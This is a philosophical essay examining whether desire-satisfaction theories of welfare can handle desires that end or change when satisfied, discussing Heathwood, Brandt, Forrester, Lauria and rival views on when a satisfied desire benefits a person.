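# Can desire-satisfaction accounts of welfare handle preferences changed by the act that satisfies them?

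## Desire-satisfaction accounts of welfare and the problem of changing desires

According to desire-satisfaction accounts of welfare in moral philosophy, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. These accounts run into trouble when getting something changes her desire for it. Suppose a woman who can't sleep watches infomercials and comes to want, more than anything, a vacuum-powered haircutting machine. She orders it, but when she unpacks it a week later, she no longer wants it at all. (The machine comes from *The Problem of Defective Desires* by the philosopher Chris Heathwood (2005), who defends the desire-satisfaction approach.) She wanted the machine only before she had it, which raises the question of whether getting it made her any better off.

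A theory of welfare is an account of what is good in itself for a person, and so of what it is to be better off. Money and health are good for people, but perhaps only because of what they lead to. In his doctoral dissertation, *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Heathwood (2005) describes why people need such a theory. Utilitarians need one because they want to maximise welfare. Economists commonly assume that one state of affairs is better for a person than another just in case she prefers it, which is already a substantive claim about welfare. Heathwood also distinguishes welfare from other scales on which people rank lives, such as moral virtue, achievement, dignity, and how good a story the life would make. This distinction matters in strange cases, because someone who recoils from a life may be reacting to its lack of dignity, which is no evidence that the person living it is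 badly off.

Forcehimes (2019), in *Asymmetrism and the Magnitudes of Welfare Benefits*, divides the task into questions about which states of affairs are good for you, how good they are, and when you benefit. Desire satisfactionists mostly agree that the good states of affairs are satisfied desires, and that satisfying a stronger desire brings a bigger benefit. They have no standard answer to the question of timing, which is the question the haircutting machine case raises.

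### What counts as getting what one wants

Desire satisfactionism is the view that satisfying a person's desires benefits her, in the basic sense, and that nothing else does. To desire something here is to have an attitude towards a proposition, namely wanting it to be true. The desire is satisfied if the proposition is true and frustrated if it is false, and on most versions of the view frustration is bad for her. Philosophers often put the same ideas in terms of preference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines as a subjective and comparative evaluation, in which an agent prefers one thing to another.

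This definition does not require a feeling of satisfaction. A desire is satisfied in the sense that an equation is satisfied, so a person can have a satisfied desire without feeling content or even knowing that it is satisfied. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* describes an author under a repressive regime whose confidant smuggles his manuscript abroad and publishes it to great acclaim, though he never learns of its success. His desire for publication is satisfied, but it is more doubtful that he is better off, and the paper uses the case to argue that a person benefits only if she is also aware of getting what she wants. That requirement would be an addition to the theory. On the plain version, the buyer's flat mood as she opens the box does not by itself determine whether she benefits; what matters is that she no longer has the desire.

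Nearly all desire satisfactionists count only intrinsic desires, meaning desires for something for its own sake. Heathwood's example is a man who wants to turn on his CD player only because he wants to hear the Pixies. If he turns it on and the speakers are broken, he has got something he wanted but is no better off. So the haircutting machine tests these accounts only if the woman wants to own it for its own sake, which would be an odd desire. If she wants it only for tidy hair, her desire for the machine doesn't count.

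### The resonance constraint and other motives

Much of the appeal of desire-satisfaction accounts comes from the resonance constraint, which holds that nothing is good for a person unless she has, or would have, a favourable attitude towards it. Heathwood's handbook chapter *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* puts this first among the arguments for the view. In the standard formulation, given by Peter Railton in 1986, whatever is intrinsically valuable for someone must connect with what he would "find in some degree compelling or attractive", at least on the supposition that he is rational and aware. Wanting something is the paradigm way of finding it attractive. It is hard to believe that a person could benefit from things that do not appeal to her and never will. The constraint therefore counts against objective-list theories, on which certain goods, such as knowledge, benefit everybody whether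 or not they care for them.

Desire-satisfaction accounts are also attractive because they can explain with a single principle how very different lives can be good, provided they are the lives people want. The view is anti-paternalistic, since a person who doesn't care for pleasure or philosophical contemplation can do well without it. It also implies that animals and infants can be well off, because they have desires, and that plants and artefacts can't, because they have none. Economists like the idea that choices reveal preferences, which would make welfare measurable, although Heathwood is less optimistic about this.

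The resonance constraint doesn't establish desire satisfactionism by itself. In *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, Alwood (2023) argues that every theory must allow that people can be alienated from their own good to some degree, and that a sophisticated objectivist can accept a resonance constraint and use it against subjectivists. If so, the constraint is a weaker reason to prefer desire theories than their defenders suppose.

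For changing desires, it matters more that Railton's formulation doesn't specify when a thing must resonate with someone to be good for her. The haircutting machine did resonate with the woman last week. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* proposes a dated version, on which a thing benefits someone at a time only if she is at least disposed to value it at that time. On this version, the machine is worthless to her from the moment she opens the box. But this goes beyond Railton's claim. One can find it compelling that a person's good can't be alien to her and still wonder whether the attitude that matters is the one she has now or the one she had last week.

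### Good in itself and good all things considered

People want things that are bad for them, which seems to be a simple refutation of desire-satisfaction accounts. In Heathwood's stock example, a thirsty man wants to drink from a river, but the water is polluted and will make him sick.

Heathwood responds by distinguishing what is *intrinsically* good for someone from what is good for her *all things considered*. A state of affairs is intrinsically good for her if, of two lives that differ only in whether it obtains, the life containing it is better for her. It is good all things considered if the life she would actually go on to lead with it is better for her than the life she would lead without it. Quenching his thirst is intrinsically good for the man but bad for him all things considered, because the resulting sickness brings a long run of frustrated desires. If both lives ended a few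 minutes after the decision, before any sickness set in, the life with the drink would clearly be better than the one with the parched throat, which shows that there is something good in the drink.

This reply seems right for polluted rivers, and it also covers part of the infomercial case. If the woman broke her budget to buy the machine, buying it was bad for her all things considered. But if the price was trivial and the purchase had no other effects, it remains unclear whether getting the machine was intrinsically good for her to any degree, and adding up consequences can't settle that.

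An act's all-things-considered goodness depends on everything the act leads to, and some acts create new desires or remove old ones. When an act creates desires, its goodness therefore depends partly on whether those desires are satisfied or frustrated.

### Brandt's problem

Richard Brandt defended a desire theory in 1979 but had given it up by 1982 because desires change over time. A person may now want something to happen that she didn't want in the past and will later wish had not happened, and Brandt saw no satisfactory way to decide which of these attitudes determines what is good for her. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, presents the problem through two examples that rule out two natural solutions.

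The obvious proposal is to count all of a person's desires, whenever she has them. In the fuller version of the birthday example in Heathwood's dissertation, Ellie loves rock and roll as a teenager and wants a live rock band at her fiftieth birthday party. She goes on wanting this for decades. A month before the party, she finds that she can't stand rock any more and wants easy listening, and she will still feel this way on the day. Her friends are planning the party and want to do what is best for her. Obviously they should play easy listening.

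On the simplest theory, the value of a satisfied desire is its average strength multiplied by how long the person has it. Suppose Ellie wants rock from the age of sixteen, at strength 5, for 407 months, which gives a total of 2,035. Her desire for easy listening has strength 10 and lasts about a month, so its total is about 10. Even if we add another 10 for her desire not to be miserable at her own party, the total for rock is about a hundred times greater. Her friends would then have to force rock on her for her own good, though she now hates it. This is a strange result for a theory that people like because it isn't paternalistic. Counting strength alone doesn't help, because we can stipulate that teenage Ellie wanted rock more strongly than middle-aged Ellie wants anything. As long as merely past desires count at all, they will outweigh present ones in some version of the case.

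Counting only present desires works for Ellie's friends a month before the party, but it fails in another case. Suppose someone wants to play pushpin, a trivial children's game, but after one more day will want poetry instead for the rest of his life. He is about to receive one or the other permanently. If only his present desires count, pushpin is the better gift, even though he will stop wanting it after a day and be stuck with it for decades.

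Some philosophers hope to avoid the problem of changing desires by appealing to the desires a person would have if she were fully informed, which they assume would not change. Heathwood objects, convincingly, that a fully informed person's intrinsic preferences can change too. Ellie might know everything about rock and easy listening at both sixteen and fifty, and still have different preferences between them at each age.

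"Present desires only" is ambiguous, because *present* could mean the time of the decision or the time when the person gets what was decided on. For Ellie the two agree, since she wants easy listening both when her friends decide and when the band plays. In the pushpin case they differ, and the later time is the one that matters. Heathwood therefore counts something as a genuine satisfaction only if the person wants it while she has it. This is the overlap requirement, or concurrentism, and R. M. Hare had adopted much the same restriction in 1981. It excludes Ellie's teenage desire, which is over by the day of the party. It also explains why poetry beats pushpin, since over forty years poetry gives the man about 14,600 days of having what he wants and only one day of frustration. On this view, Brandt abandoned the approach too early. Not everyone accepts the remedy, and there are rival accounts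 of timing for the many cases in which a desire and its object never coincide. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (2025) is about these cases.

### When the act changes the desires

Both examples are easier than they might have been because the person's desires over time don't depend on which option is chosen. Ellie's taste changes whatever her friends book, and the man's interest in pushpin runs out after a day whichever gift he receives. The only open question is which option fits those desires better. Leaving frustrated desires aside, let $d_t(x)$ be how strongly the person wants option $x$ at time $t$. Under the overlap requirement, the value of $x$ for that person is the sum of $d_t(x)$ over the times at which $x$ obtains. We can calculate the value of option $y$ from the same set of desires and compare the two.

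If the choice itself affects what she wants, there is no single timetable of desires. She would have different desires if $x$ happened than if $y$ happened, so each option is scored against a different set. Heathwood introduced the overlap requirement against Brandt with examples in which desires change independently of the act. Its success there is little evidence about cases in which the act changes them, though he did apply it to one such case, discussed below. An act can alter desires without satisfying any, create the desire it satisfies, or end the desire it satisfies.

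A person who can't get what she really wants may adapt her preferences to her predicament until she wants only what she already has, though nothing outside her head has improved. Her desires and their objects now overlap perfectly, so the overlap requirement gives a desire satisfactionist no grounds for complaint. Heathwood grants that this looks like an unfortunate situation and that the theory may be unable to accommodate that intuition. The simplest case of this kind is deletion, in which someone removes a desire without replacing it.

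Derek Parfit gives the standard example of a created desire. He offers to inject you with an addictive drug. Every morning from then on, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will supply as much of the drug as you need. If welfare is the sum of satisfied desires minus frustrated ones, you should accept, even if you often wish that you weren't an addict, but hardly anyone would. The overlap requirement doesn't help here either, because each morning you get the drug while you want it. Created desires don't always look suspect, however. Suppose the haircutting machine arrives and the woman is delighted with it for years. Marketing created her desire, but Heathwood says that she is better off for having the machine, and he thinks it would be paternalistic to deny it. Somebody induced the desire in both cases, so anyone who rejects the drug but accepts the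 machine needs to find some other difference between them.

The remaining cases are desire-ending acts, such as that of the woman whose desire vanished as she opened the box. Henry Sidgwick complained that the things people most want often turn out to be "Dead Sea apples", dust and ashes in the eating. Heathwood himself extends the overlap requirement to this case. On his view, the desire is gone once the object arrives, so it is not genuinely satisfied and the person does not benefit. He suspects that most desires stirred up by advertising end this way. This verdict is plausible for the disappointed buyer.

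The overlap requirement works less well in the river case if the water is clean. During the first few gulps the man is still thirsty, so his desire to drink overlaps with his drinking. But Heathwood describes the desire as one to quench his thirst within the hour, and once the man has quenched it, he presumably no longer has that desire. Read strictly, the requirement would treat the drink like the haircutting machine, even though the drink leaves the man content and the machine leaves the woman with a box she doesn't want.

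## The requirement that desire and satisfaction overlap in time

The drinker at the clean river and the buyer of the haircutting machine seem to be in very different positions, so a theory that treats them alike is probably wrong. Whether the overlap requirement treats them alike depends on how one states it and on whether the drinker really stops wanting anything when his thirst goes. In *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, Paul Forrester states the requirement this way: a person benefits from the satisfaction of her desire for $p$ only at times when she desires $p$ and $p$ obtains. If she wants $p$ from Monday to Wednesday, and $p$ obtains from Wednesday to Friday, she benefits on Wednesday.

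Philosophers have used the name "concurrentism" for several different claims. Mariqueo-Russell, in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, lists four questions that can have "concurrentist" answers, including what it takes for a desire to count as fulfilled, when its fulfilment affects someone's welfare, and how much. Heathwood uses overlap as a condition on what counts as satisfying a desire, whereas Forrester uses it to say when a person benefits. How much the person benefits needs a separate answer. Concurrentism also has weaker and stronger versions, and Sarch (2013), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Time*, settles on one he calls Weak Concurrentism as the desire satisfactionist's most promising option.

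### How much a person benefits, and when

Forrester answers it with what he calls the standard benefit function. At any time $t$, the benefit a person gets from a satisfied desire equals the strength of the desire at $t$:

$$B(t) = S(t)$$

If someone's desire for her coffee has strength 6 while she drinks the first half and strength 2 while she drinks the rest, she gets a benefit of 6 and then a benefit of 2. The function covers one desire at a time, and Forrester leaves open how to combine the results for different desires. Heathwood adds up satisfactions and subtracts frustrations, so wanting something at strength 6 and not having it counts as −6.

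Lacking a desire is the same as having it at strength zero, so if $p$ comes about after the desire has gone, the benefit is zero, however badly the person once wanted it. Forrester accepts this because he extends the dated version of the resonance constraint to amounts, so that a thing benefits someone at a time in proportion to its appeal to her then. He argues that if benefit could be out of proportion to appeal, something other than the person's own attitudes would have to explain the difference, and desire satisfactionists should be reluctant to believe in any such thing. This argument won't persuade anyone who rejects the dated version.

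There is also a gap in the derivation. Forrester writes the function for all times, and he calls a desire satisfied if its object obtains at some time or other. Taken literally, the function then gives a full benefit on days when the person wants $p$ and doesn't have it, as long as $p$ turns up eventually. He clearly doesn't intend this. The overlap requirement needs a proviso:

$$B(t) = S(t) \text{ if } p \text{ obtains at } t, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

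The support for requiring desire and satisfaction to overlap in time comes from a kind of case that Forrester describes with letters, not from the idea that benefit varies with the strength of desire. For example, a man might long for snow all summer and sunshine all winter, but get snow in winter and sunshine in summer. Without the requirement, he would benefit all year round, even though he never has what he wants at the time he wants it.

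### Tensed and dated objects

Whether the proviso excludes anything depends on what sort of proposition $p$ is. A tensed proposition, such as *the cat is on the mat*, is true at some times and false at others. A dated one, such as *the cat is on the mat at noon on 5 May*, is always true if it is ever true.

Suppose a woman wants, from 1 May onwards, that her sister visit on 5 May, and the sister does. It is already true on 1 May that the sister visits on 5 May, so on 1 May the woman has both the desire and its object, and she benefits four days before the visit. The same is true of every other day on which she has the desire. If the objects of desire are dated, then, the overlap requirement is equivalent to the view that a person benefits from a satisfied desire whenever she has that desire. Forrester, who holds the overlap requirement, accepts this result, so he has no argument against that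 view if objects are dated.

This matters because some of the desires that made trouble for Brandt are dated. Ellie wanted rock *at her fiftieth birthday party*. If the object of her desire is a dated proposition, and her friends do book the rock band, then her desire overlapped with its object for all 407 months, and the requirement no longer rules out the enormous total that Heathwood wanted it to rule out. Heathwood partly concedes this when he admits that the concept of concurrence "may be less than perfectly clear" and asks whether desires about the future or the past can ever be concurrently satisfied. He doesn't pursue the question because he prefers a different theory.

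One repair is to require that the desire overlap with the desired event, rather than with the period in which the proposition about the event is true. The party takes place on a single evening, so Ellie's desire for rock at the party meets the requirement only if she still has it that evening. Most defenders of the requirement presumably have this in mind, and it gives the right answer in her case. It is harder to apply to desires whose objects do not occur at a particular time, such as the desire that one's life as a whole follow a certain pattern.

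For some desires, we don't need to choose between the two readings. If a person wants on 5 May that $p$ be so on 5 May, the desire and its object have the same date, so both readings give the same score. What the requirement implies is easiest to see in a series of such desires.

### A ten-day example

Each day for ten days, someone wants, at strength 6, $p$ to be true that day. $p$ is false on the first four days, which lowers her total welfare by 24. How her total changes after that depends on what happens on day 5.

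If $p$ arrives on day 5 and stays, and she goes on wanting it, she gets six days of satisfaction worth 36, and her total is −24 + 36 = 12. If the arrival of $p$ ends her desire, there is nothing to score from then on, and her total stays at −24. If $p$ never arrives but a pill deletes her desire on the morning of day 5, her total is again −24. If $p$ never arrives and she keeps wanting it, she is frustrated for all ten days and ends with −60.

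Under the overlap requirement, a desire-ending act therefore ranks equal to deletion. Both leave her 36 better off than if nothing had happened, and they do so only by stopping the losses. In one life $p$ is true for six days and in the other it never is, but this doesn't change the sum.

Some desire satisfactionists may not want to count frustrations against welfare. Then the desire that lasts is worth 36 and everything else is worth zero. A desire-ending act still ties with deletion, but it now also ties with doing nothing. So whether someone benefits from being given a thing she will stop wanting when it arrives depends entirely on whether going without it was bad for her.

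Arguably, different kinds of desire need different treatment here. Mariqueo-Russell reports a proposal by Daniel Pallies that divides desires into attractions and aversions. On this proposal, satisfying an attraction is good for a person but frustrating it isn't bad for her, whereas frustrating an aversion is bad for her but satisfying it isn't good. If the person in the example is attracted to $p$, only her satisfactions count, and if she is averse to being without $p$, only her frustrations do.

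| What happens on day 5 | Both count | Only satisfactions count (attraction) | Only frustrations count (aversion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ arrives and the desire lasts | 12 | 36 | −24 |
| $p$ arrives and ends the desire | −24 | 0 | −24 |
| The desire is gone, without $p$ | −24 | 0 | −24 |
| Nothing changes | −60 | 0 | −60 |

The top three rows of the aversion column are level. Someone with a headache wants it gone, takes an aspirin, and stops thinking about it. According to Pallies's proposal, she loses nothing when the desire ends, because continuing to want to be free of the headache would not have benefited her. This may be why so many acts that end a desire seem fine. Attractions are the problem for the overlap requirement, since there the difference between a desire that lasts and one that ends is 36 points.

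One might also object that the first four days shouldn't always count as a loss. Mariqueo-Russell distinguishes frustration from anticipation. A person who wants to go for a walk at some time before sunset isn't frustrated at noon, because the period she had in mind hasn't ended. If the person in the example had wanted $p$ to be true at some point during the ten days, her total at the start of day 5 would have been zero instead of −24. But a desire-ending act would still give the same total as deletion.

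Treating the satisfaction of a desire as no better than its loss seems about right for the haircutting machine, since the woman might as well have lost interest before placing the order. It seems much less plausible for a novelist who has wanted for years to finish a book. Finishing the book would end her desire to finish it, and so would a pill, but hardly anyone would say that she might as well take the pill.

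The two are exactly equal only if the desire ends at the moment its object arrives. One day of overlap would bring the total in the example up to −18. But one second would add only about 0.00007, since a day has 86,400 seconds, and desires for outcomes normally overlap with their satisfaction only this briefly. Mariqueo-Russell compares wanting to play a ninety-minute game of football with wanting to reach the summit of Everest. Heathwood treats desires as existing at instants or over very brief intervals. If those intervals last a second, the game contains 5,400 satisfactions and reaching the summit contains one, so the climber would need a desire 5,400 times as strong to benefit equally. A defender can reply that the climber will go on being glad to have climbed the mountain. In response, Mariqueo-Russell supposes that the world ends just after the game or just after the climber reaches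 the top, leaving no time to be glad. It still doesn't seem that the footballer did thousands of times better.

His own remedy replaces the standard benefit function. The amount of benefit depends on the average strength of the desire over its whole life, and grows with the length of time the person has had it. He is neutral about whether to keep the overlap requirement as well. If it is kept, a moment of overlap is enough for the full benefit, and all the novelist's years of wanting count. But this puts an absurd amount of weight on that moment. The buyer gets no benefit if she loses interest in the haircutting machine as she cuts the tape, but her whole week of wanting it counts if she loses interest a second after she sees it.

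### Can anyone want what she already has?

According to a long tradition, no desire outlives its satisfaction, at least once the person knows that she has what she wanted. If so, desire-ending acts are common. In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates argues that nobody desires what he already has, and that a healthy man who says he wants health must mean that he wants to stay healthy. L. W. Sumner, who rejects desire-satisfaction accounts of welfare, also takes desire to be forward-looking.

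According to what Lauria (2017), in *The ‘Guise of the Ought-to-Be’*, calls the death of desire principle, a desire for $p$ ceases to exist once the person represents $p$ as obtaining, for instance by coming to believe it. In his example, Mary takes Sam to see Niagara Falls, and while they are looking at it Sam says he wants to see Niagara Falls. Mary is understandably puzzled. Sam might want to *continue* seeing the Falls, but that would be a different desire. Lauria finds versions of the principle in Aquinas, Descartes, Hobbes, Locke and Sartre. He thinks denying it would be problematic, because something similar holds for related states of mind. It is odd, for example, to intend to do something one believes one has already done.

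If the principle is true, the overlap requirement leaves almost nothing that could count as a benefit. On Lauria's formulation, a desire ends when the person believes that its object obtains, so the two can still overlap as long as she doesn't find out. In the ten-day example, she would end up with 12 if $p$ became true on day 5 and nobody told her, but with −24 if somebody did, so the good news would lower her total by 36 points. People could benefit only from satisfactions they didn't notice, like the author whose book came out abroad without his hearing of it, while ordinary frustrations would still count in full. Nobody should accept this, so anyone who wants to keep the overlap requirement has to reject the principle or find an attitude that it doesn't cover.

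A natural reply is that thirst lasts through the drinking. The man at the river is still thirsty after the first gulp, knows he is drinking, and wants to be drinking. Heathwood gives a similar example from his own life. His wife unexpectedly began to massage his shoulders while he was working, and he instantly wanted to be feeling what he was feeling. If she had asked whether to continue, he would have said yes.

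These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Saying yes to "Shall I keep it up?" expresses a desire for the massage to continue, which Lauria allows. And desires to continue don't save the overlap requirement by themselves. Suppose that at each moment the drinker wants only to be drinking at the next moment. When the next moment comes, he believes that he is drinking, so his desire about that moment has ended and he now has one about the moment after. None of his desires overlaps in time with its object. One could say that he still benefits from them because their dated objects are true while he has them, but that is the collapsed version of the requirement, and it would let the buyer benefit from the machine while she is waiting for it.

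Graham Oddie, whom Lauria cites as an opponent of the principle, has a better argument. A woman wants God to exist and is delighted when an argument convinces her that he does. Later she finds a flaw in it and returns to doubt and disappointment. The simplest explanation is that she had the same preference all along, even while she believed it was satisfied. It would be strange if the desire had vanished when she was convinced and an exact copy had appeared when she found the flaw.

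Lauria can reply that what lasted was a favourable evaluation, which he takes to be distinct from desire and compatible with believing that one has the thing. The dispute then starts to look partly verbal. Forrester describes a proposal by Hasko von Kriegstein on which a single favourable attitude goes by two names. A person *desires* $p$ if she has the attitude and doesn't believe that $p$ obtains, and *takes pleasure in* $p$ if she has it and does believe this. These definitions make the death of desire principle trivially true, but only the attitude's name has to change when she comes to believe that $p$ obtains. The important questions for a theory of welfare are whether the attitude itself continues and whether it is the kind that makes satisfaction good for someone.

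### Genuine attraction

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, describes an attitude that seems to fit. He borrows a story from Justin Gosling about a man who has been working indoors all morning and longs for a walk in the country. A note then arrives from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed, and the man goes to see him with a sinking heart. The visit must in one sense be what he most wanted, since he freely chose it, but in another sense he didn't want to go at all.

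Heathwood calls the first kind of wanting behavioural desire, a disposition to act in ways that would bring about the desire's object if the person's beliefs are right. The other kind is genuine attraction, in which the person finds the thing appealing, is at least somewhat enthusiastic about it, and tends to view it with pleasure. He argues that only genuine attraction matters for welfare. He wants to explain, for instance, why it isn't in someone's interest to give a friend the last slice of pizza purely out of duty, even though she chooses to. His reasons don't depend on whether a desire can survive its own satisfaction, so the distinction is less likely to be just a way to save the overlap requirement.

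The death of desire principle is most convincing for behavioural desire. This is a disposition to try to bring something about, and once the person believes that the thing is so, there is nothing left to bring about. This is also why Lauria's comparison with intention seems apt. But attraction need not aim at producing anything. Heathwood allows that a person can be attracted to an event that is occurring or has already occurred, and he describes an addict who stays attracted to the way the drug makes him feel while he is feeling it. Sam can find seeing the Falls just as appealing when he is standing in front of them as he did in the car.

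Once the requirement is restated in terms of attraction, the clean river case differs from the haircutting machine case. The man on the bank is not disposed to keep drinking, but he still finds it very agreeable not to be thirsty, so his attraction to having quenched his thirst overlaps with his having done so. The woman with the box finds nothing appealing about owning the machine. Heathwood's theory can therefore yield the intuitive result that the man benefits and the woman doesn't.

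Acts that strictly end a desire are therefore probably rarer than they first seemed, but many acts weaken one, because people get used to what they have. If $p$ arrives on day 5 of the example and the person's attraction drops from 6 to 2, she gets 12 from the last six days and ends with a total of −12. To break even, her attraction would have to average 4 after $p$ arrives. On the standard benefit function, a life of eager wanting followed by mild contentment can easily have negative total welfare, at least if wanting counts as frustration.

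Some attractions are also barely felt. Mariqueo-Russell points out that people strongly want to keep their jobs but don't feel this desire until the job is in danger. He infers that the strength of a desire isn't the strength of the feeling. That is plausible for desires in general, but Heathwood defines the strength of an attraction as the degree of appeal or enthusiasm, and he treats affect as part of what attraction is. Heathwood would have to say either that a contented employee benefits from her job only on the rare occasions she thinks about it, or that she can be dispositionally attracted to something while her mind is on other things. The second option seems better, but it leaves unclear how to quantify an attraction that nobody is feeling.

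Another drawback, though some people won't see it as one, is that the desire theory may end up close to hedonism. Heathwood holds that anyone who is attracted to something and believes that it obtains thereby takes pleasure in it. If he is right, every satisfaction that a person knows about is a pleasure, which is a problem for anyone who turned to desire theories to get away from hedonism. The two theories would then differ only over satisfactions that nobody notices and pleasures that rest on mistakes. The two ways of adding a mental condition to the overlap requirement deal with precisely these cases.

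### Requiring awareness

Forrester thinks overlap is necessary but not enough. To benefit at a time, a person must also be aware at that time that $p$ and that she desires $p$. He uses "awareness" to mean a conscious form of knowledge, so she can't be aware of something false. Suppose $p$ becomes true on day 5 of the example and the person learns about it on day 8. If days 5 to 7 count as neutral, her total is −24 + 18 = −6, compared with 12 if overlap alone were enough.

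Learning later that you got what you wanted isn't always enough for you to benefit. In one of Forrester's cases, you want a friend to get a promotion, and she gets it but doesn't tell you. You and she then fall out so badly that you stop wanting her to have it, and long afterwards you learn that she was promoted back when you still wanted it. He thinks you never benefit, because the time when you had what you wanted didn't overlap with the time when you knew about the promotion.

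He also requires that the person be aware of the object in the same way in which she wants it. Lois Lane wants to kiss Superman and wants not to kiss Clark Kent, who are the same man. She is doing well while she knows only that she has kissed Superman, and she becomes worse off when she learns that he is Clark Kent. This condition might explain some disappointments without supposing that a desire has ended. Perhaps the infomercial made the woman want effortless haircuts at home, but when she opens the box she is aware of the product as an attachment for a vacuum cleaner. She could then fail to benefit even if she still wants effortless haircuts at home.

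The best argument for an awareness requirement is a case in which all of a person's desires are satisfied but she believes that none of them are. She is miserable every day, yet the overlap requirement alone implies that she is perfectly well off. Other cases are less decisive. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger once and, out of sympathy, wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger later does, but Parfit never hears of it. The recovery doesn't seem to make Parfit's life go better, but, as Heathwood notes, he may no longer have the desire by then, in which case the overlap requirement alone gives the right answer.

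One could also try to explain the miserable person by supposing that people who want $p$ usually want to know whether $p$ is so, which would mean that she has many frustrated desires after all. Forrester objects with two duplicates of Parfit, in different universes, who want the number of atoms in their universe to be prime. Each has this desire at strength 10, wants at strength 1 to know whether it is satisfied, and never finds out. The one in the universe where the number is prime scores 10 − 1 = 9, and the other scores −10 − 1 = −11. Forrester thinks it absurd that their lives should differ in value when neither knows which universe he is in. Many people will agree about atoms, but anyone who believes in unnoticed benefits already thinks that lives can differ in this way, so the example mostly makes the disagreement explicit.

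Unnoticed harms and benefits are sometimes plausible. James Griffin says that if someone cheats you out of an inheritance you never expected, you might not know but still be worse off. Parfit describes an exile who wants very much for his children's lives to go well but is cut off from all news of them. Forrester argues that if your friend will never learn whether she has got what she wanted, you have no reason to bring it about while she still wants it, since nobody could complain if you chose some other time. But the heir can't complain about being cheated either, because he doesn't know about it, and that hardly shows that he lost nothing. So the awareness requirement gets its best case right but has some rather implausible implications elsewhere. It also increases the number of satisfied desires that don't add to welfare, because a desire must now survive until the news arrives.

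### Requiring only belief

Heathwood's preferred theory, Subjective Desire Satisfactionism, drops the requirement that $p$ obtain. A person benefits when she intrinsically desires $p$ and believes at the same time that $p$ obtains, so the required overlap is between two states of mind. The benefit equals the strength of the desire. If she instead believes that $p$ doesn't obtain, she loses the same amount.

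On his view, therefore, a person who now wants something to happen next month, and believes that it will, benefits now. In his version of the birthday example, as long as the person wants rock on his fiftieth, believing that he will get it is good for him. He writes, "Optimistic anticipation is a good thing."

The effect on desire-ending acts is large. In a variant of the ten-day example, the person wants on days 1 to 4, at strength 6, that $p$ be so on day 5, and is confident that it will be. On day 5, $p$ becomes true and she loses interest. Her total is +24, all from before day 5. The woman who ordered the haircutting machine would likewise have had a good week, provided she wanted to own the machine for its own sake and trusted the shop to send it. Many people will recognise this, having enjoyed looking forward to a purchase far more than the purchase itself.

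On the subjective theory, however, the machine itself contributes nothing to the benefit, so her week would have been just as good, at least until she noticed, if the shop had taken her money and never meant to send anything. Forrester objects that if false beliefs are enough, self-deception is the more efficient way to become better off whenever it is easier than getting what one wants. He calls the result "ersatz well-being". Heathwood is prepared to accept that deceived people can be very well off, and he attributes the contrary intuition to people also ranking lives on scales other than welfare. His position is consistent, but it gives up the idea that attracted many people to desire theories, which is that people benefit from getting what they want.

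For those who can't accept this, Heathwood offers an optional requirement that the belief be true. The dishonest shop's customer then gains nothing from her week of waiting, while the honest shop's customer still gains the full amount. But a true belief about next week is a belief in a dated proposition, so the amended theory is the collapsed version of the overlap requirement plus a condition about belief. It still implies that the honest shop's customer benefits from the machine before it arrives, even though she won't want it when it does.

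## Other answers to when a satisfied desire benefits someone

Some philosophers accept, for reasons unrelated to a person's beliefs, that she can benefit from something before she has it. They disagree with defenders of the overlap requirement about when a satisfied desire benefits someone. In *Well-Being at a Time*, Bradley (2016) explains why this question is harder for desire theories than for hedonism. Hedonists hold that a time is good for a person if she feels pleasure then. But a satisfied desire has two parts, the wanting and the thing wanted, and these can be years apart.

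A desire can come before or after its object obtains. Bradley imagines a girl who wants to become an astronaut and grows up to be one. Suppose that by then she has lost all interest in space and takes the job for the salary. Her desire was future-directed and ended before its object obtained. Bradley also describes someone who wants, the morning after a party, not to have made a fool of himself. Suppose that he didn't, but was having too much fun during the party to care. His desire is past-directed and began after its object obtained.

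Dorsey (2011), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, and Donald Bruckner defend the time-of-desire view, on which a person benefits when she has the desire, no matter when its object obtains. The astronaut benefits in childhood and the partygoer benefits this morning. On the time-of-object view, a person benefits when the object obtains, so the astronaut benefits as an adult and the partygoer benefited last night. H. E. Baber is one of the few who hold this view. She accepts that if a journal's editors take her paper after her death, she benefits at the moment they decide.

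Eden Lin describes a view on which a person benefits at whichever of the two times is later, so the astronaut benefits as an adult and the partygoer benefits this morning. As Forcehimes stresses, Lin doesn't endorse this later-time view. He is neutral between it and the overlap requirement, and claims only that it is the best option for desire satisfactionists who think people can benefit without overlap.

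Duncan Purves proposes that a person benefits at a *fusion* of the two times. A class that meets on Mondays and Fridays takes place at a time made up of both days. Similarly, on this view, the astronaut benefits at a time made up of part of her childhood and part of her adulthood, though she doesn't benefit in either part. Frederick Choo finds this puzzling in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, since part of the class does take place on Monday.

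Choo defends a view on which past-directed desires can benefit a person while she has them, but future-directed desires can't benefit her if she has lost them by the time what she wanted happens. On this view, the partygoer benefits this morning, but the astronaut never benefits. Bradley had already described this view and found it nearly as plausible as the overlap requirement, though he didn't adopt it.

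Finally, atemporalists such as Harry Silverstein and Ben Bramble hold that when something benefits a person, it doesn't do so at any particular time. The table covers only cases in which the desire and its object never overlap.

| View | Past-directed desire | Future-directed desire |
|---|---|---|
| Time of desire | Benefit while she has the desire | Benefit while she has the desire |
| Time of object | Benefit when the object obtains | Benefit when the object obtains |
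| Later time | Benefit while she has the desire | Benefit when the object obtains |
| Fusion | Benefit at the two times together | Benefit at the two times together |
| Choo's view | Benefit while she has the desire | No benefit |
| Overlap requirement | No benefit | No benefit |
| Atemporalism | Any benefit is at no particular time | Any benefit is at no particular time |

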